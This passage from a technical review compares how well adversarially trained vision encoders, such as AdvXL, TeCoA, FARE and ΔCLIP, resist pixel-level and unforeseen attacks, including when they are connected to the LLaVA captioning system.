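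Training on a billion attacked images would normally take too much computation. AdvXL therefore starts with small images and a single PGD step, then switches to full-size images and three steps for a much shorter final stage. In a test with a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1K, starting with images at half the width and height cut the first stage's computation by 75%, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and accuracy under 20-step PGD by 2.0 points. Skipping the final stage reduced accuracy under PGD much more, from 52.5% to 39.3%.

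The two largest models were trained on DataComp-1B and then on ImageNet-1K. The figures for the smaller one come from Wang, Li and colleagues, and the figures for the larger one come from their code page. The attacks are the full AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search, run on 5,000 images.

| Model | Clean (%) | L-infinity, 4/255 (%) | L2, limit 2 (%) | L1, limit 75 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
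| ViT-H/14 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 |
| ViT-g/14 | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

The ViT-g/14 exceeded the previous best L-infinity-trained models by 11.4 points under the L-infinity attack used in training, 14.2 under L2 and 12.9 under L1. Its gains were therefore larger on the two norms it was not trained against.

But the L2 attack overlaps heavily with the training attack. An image of 336 × 336 pixels has 338,688 color values. If an attacker spreads an L2 change of 2 evenly over them, each value changes by

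$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{338{,}688}} \approx 0.0034,$$

which is less than one color step, well within the four steps of the training attack. Only an attacker who concentrates the change on fewer pixels leaves the familiar range. L1 attacks favor such concentrated changes, since a total of 75 is enough to change 150 values by half their full range. That may be why accuracy under the L1 attack is so much lower.

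In OODRobustBench, accuracy under the training attack predicted accuracy under other Lp attacks much better than it predicted accuracy under non-Lp attacks. AdvXL's gains against L2 and L1 attacks may therefore mostly reflect the same improvement as its gain against L-infinity attacks. They don't show that it would withstand optimized snow or kaleidoscope patterns.

Clean accuracy alone probably doesn't predict these gains either. The most accurate of the 20 robust ImageNet models listed in OODRobustBench has 78.9% clean accuracy, so the ViT-g/14 is 5 points ahead. At the slope of 0.9 calculated earlier for those models, a 5-point lead would predict a gain of 4.5 points under unforeseen attacks, far less than 14.2 or 12.9. The comparison is rough because the two sets of attacks differ.

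### Robust encoders in systems that describe images

Malik and colleagues tested whether robust encoders stay robust when connected to a language model. They used ImageNet images to fit a linear map from each encoder's features to those of ordinary CLIP. They then classified images under a 10-step PGD attack at 1/255 by comparing the mapped features with CLIP's text descriptions.

A ViT-B and a ResNet-101, both adversarially trained on ImageNet-1K alone, fell below 60% accuracy on every dataset, while the ViT-H and ViT-g from AdvXL largely kept their robustness. All four encoders were adversarially trained, so adversarial training alone doesn't explain the gap. The larger networks were also trained on far more data, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of data.

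The researchers then built the encoders into LLaVA, which answers questions about images and describes them. The results below are for its captions of everyday photographs, scored by how closely they match captions written by people.

| Image encoder | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 |
| FARE⁴ | 117.3 | 35.1 |
| AdvXL ViT-H | 108.4 | 73.6 |
| AdvXL ViT-g | 110.4 | 76.6 |

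AdvXL's encoders scored twice as high as FARE under attack, though they produced slightly worse captions for clean images. Malik and colleagues trained the language model together with AdvXL's encoders but plugged FARE into an existing system, a difference that may explain some of AdvXL's advantage. In the ΔCLIP comparison, attacking a billion images during pretraining also improved robustness more than a short adversarial stage at the end.

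### Adversarial inputs that nobody optimized pixel by pixel

CLIP models made robust to Lp attacks can be less accurate on other kinds of misleading images. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on images that mislead classifiers without small pixel changes. Six were robust versions of CLIP, four trained with FARE and two with TeCoA. The six averaged 34.2% accuracy on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, both lower than ordinary CLIP. RTA-100 contains 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words physically attached, for example on a handwritten label.

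The models in each group may differ in size, which makes the averages hard to compare. The table from Wang, Xie and colleagues gives a much better-controlled comparison for ImageNet-A. CLIP ViT-L/14 and TeCoA⁴ have the same architecture and original pretraining, and their clean accuracies differ by only 0.6 points, but TeCoA⁴ is 51 points less accurate on ImageNet-A.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on ImageNet makes the encoder overfit to that narrow dataset. This is probably part of the cause, but the attacks used in training also contribute. Raising the limit on perturbation size from 2/255 to 4/255, with the same training images, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A by a further 12.7 points for TeCoA and 16.9 for FARE, while clean accuracy fell by only 5.2 and 3.7 points.

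ΔCLIP avoids the worst of this loss. It scores 46.1% on ImageNet-A, about the same as an ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M (46.5%). But ΔCLIP is a larger network and takes larger images, and larger images alone raise the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP on this set from 70.8% to 77.5%. An ordinary CLIP with ΔCLIP's size and data might well do better.

Jia and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to find prompts, such as descriptions of animals in fog or wearing clothes, that made an image generator produce images a classifier got wrong. Ordinary CLIP was only 38.3% accurate on these images. SigLIP 2 was the most robust model overall in the audit. It was trained on far more image-text pairs than the original CLIP, but its training objective and choice of data also differ. Because none of these tests involves searching for changes to a particular photograph, they are evidence about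 unforeseen inputs but not about the optimized attacks in ImageNet-UA.

### Scale or adversarial training

No comparison in these studies fully isolates the effect of pretraining scale, though some partly do. Ordinary CLIP, pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs without adversarial training, has no protection against attacks at 4/255. A brief adversarial stage on 1.28 million images raises its accuracy under attack from zero to as much as 42.5%, so adversarial training accounts for that part of the gain.

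Web-scale pretraining doesn't seem to make this stage more effective than adversarial training from scratch. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 only on attacked ImageNet-1K images, for 200 passes at full image size and a short final stage. It reached 75.5% clean accuracy and 54.5% under 20-step PGD, presumably at 4/255. TeCoA⁴, a larger network with ordinary pretraining on 400 million image-text pairs, had nearly the same clean accuracy but only 42.5% under attack.

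The attack on TeCoA⁴ was stronger, which explains some of the difference. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50, its accuracy was about 5 points lower under a similar attack than under PGD. Subtracting 5 points from the gap would still leave the ViT-B/16 about 7 points ahead. Many passes of adversarial training on a small dataset thus seem to improve robustness more than standard pretraining on a huge dataset followed by a few adversarial passes.

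The effect of model size is easier to judge within AdvXL, where the ViT-H and ViT-g used the same datasets and training schedule and have the same clean accuracy. The larger ViT-g is 0.6 to 1.2 points more accurate under the three attacks. With 5,000 test images, the standard error of a single accuracy near 70% is about 0.65 points, so this small advantage is uncertain.

ΔCLIP's 17.5-point lead over TeCoA⁴ shows that much more adversarial training can add robustness at equal clean accuracy. But ΔCLIP was trained on both more distinct images and more attacked images in total, so the lead could come from the larger dataset, longer training or both. Separating the two effects would require training the same network on a fixed number of attacked images and varying only how many distinct images they come from. Because the two models' clean accuracies are 0.1 points apart, testing both on ImageNet-UA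 would also show whether the lead extends beyond Lp attacks.
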